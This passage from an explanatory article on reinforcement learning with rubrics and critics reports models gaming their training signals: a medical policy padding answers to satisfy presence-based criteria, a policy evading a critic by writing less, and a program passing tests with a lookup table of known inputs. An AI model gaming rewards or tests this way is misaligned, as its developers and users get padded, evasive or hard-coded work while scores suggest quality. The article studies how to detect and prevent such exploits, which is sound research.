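|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell less when the judge used in training was better. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

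The judges who worked without the rubrics still had instructions that listed the five specific qualities in the table and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they probably contributed to the 78.4%, and no doctors compared the answers.

The preference for the original was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. The panel favored it on 407 (57%) of the 718 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner. A likely reason for the smaller loss in quality is that answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics penalize faults more heavily, but that can't explain the difference, because the policy was the same and these judges didn't see the rubrics.

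### Why longer answers meet more criteria

In the rubrics used for training, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of a fault, including 3.6% for criteria that required the judge to check whether statements were true. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

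The policy writes without access to the rubric, which lists the facts that earn credit. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the medical rubrics, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice the most that training achieved without them. The model could already produce most of the content. Without the list, a policy can improve its chances of earning credit by mentioning more facts.

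Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5% of the total weight, and a 10% chance of being false. On average, it gains 1 point out of 100 from that criterion. If correctness has 3.6% of the weight, the sentence loses at most 0.36 points on average from the risk of error. Once an answer contains one error, it has already failed the correctness criterion, so further errors don't lower the score. A similar imbalance led to the padded explanations of authorization decisions.

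The medical policy behaved as this reasoning predicts. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for presence, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for absence, down from 51.6%. It also met more than twice as large a share of the criteria for safety disclaimers as before. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more criteria for presence tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. These are correlations from single training runs, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by retraining with different weights.

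A rubric's preference for length comes from criteria that people can read and change, unlike the length bias of a preference reward model. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 70 preference pairs to derive a general rubric that included clarity and conciseness. They then labeled training pairs with this rubric for the same Qwen model as in the checklist study. The trained model scored 57.0 on Arena-Hard with the adjustment for style, compared with 50.3 for Skywork and 48.4 for the checklists. Without the adjustment, it scored 54.2, slightly below the other two. Xie and colleagues copied the other scores from the checklist study, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

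Both studies trained on labeled pairs, which gives a policy less opportunity to search for exploits than hundreds of steps of GRPO. Neither tested whether a criterion for conciseness would hold up under GRPO. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random subset of criteria at each step. Leaving criteria out may make any one of them harder to exploit, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

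### A critic that chooses what to check

A rubric written in advance can't cover a mistake that nobody expected. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model, called a critic, to read each response and name one thing that is probably wrong with it. An external checker then tests only that point. If the response passes, the policy gets a reward of 1 and the critic gets 0, and if it fails, the rewards are reversed.

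Suppose a response $y$ is acceptable only if it meets every criterion in a set $\mathcal{C}$, which may be too large to list. If $R(y,c)$ is 1 when $y$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, the true reward is the lowest of these values, and training aims for

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,c)\big]$$

where the critic chooses $c$ after reading $y$. A perfect critic would find a failed criterion whenever one existed, so a single check would give the same verdict as checking everything. A real critic misses some failures, and training it alongside the policy is meant to keep it looking in the right places.

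Wu and colleagues first tested this on short biographies. In an example from the preprint, *RLAC* (2025), a biography states that Albert Einstein was born in New York City. The critic should pick out that claim, and the checker compares it with Wikipedia. The checker also confirms that the claim appears in the biography, so the critic can't earn reward by inventing an error. The table shows average results for eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

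| Training signal | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| ArmoRM reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and checker | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic achieved slightly better accuracy than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, both the checker's verdicts and the critic's learning mattered. Replacing the verdicts with random ones left the policy slightly less accurate than before training. With a critic that didn't learn, 82.5% of the policy's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% for the full method, but the policy wrote only 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. It had learned to evade the critic partly by saying less.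 Because the checker penalizes false claims but not omissions, it encourages the policy to write less, the opposite of a rubric that mostly rewards including content.

For programming, the critic reads a program and writes one test input that might break it. The checker runs the program and compares its output with that of a stored solution that neither model can see. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over nine benchmark scores rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 after training on a fixed set of tests and 55.3 with a reward model. These differences are small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the policy solved three more with the learning critic and one more with the frozen critic. But the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

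A critic of this kind could catch the lookup table in the median example by reading the table and testing lists that aren't in it. The policy could then no longer pass by storing answers to known inputs. The critic would not catch the version that reorders the caller's list, because the checker compares only outputs. It lets a verifier test more inputs, but the verifier still can't check a quality such as readability or tact unless the developer has a reliable way to test it.
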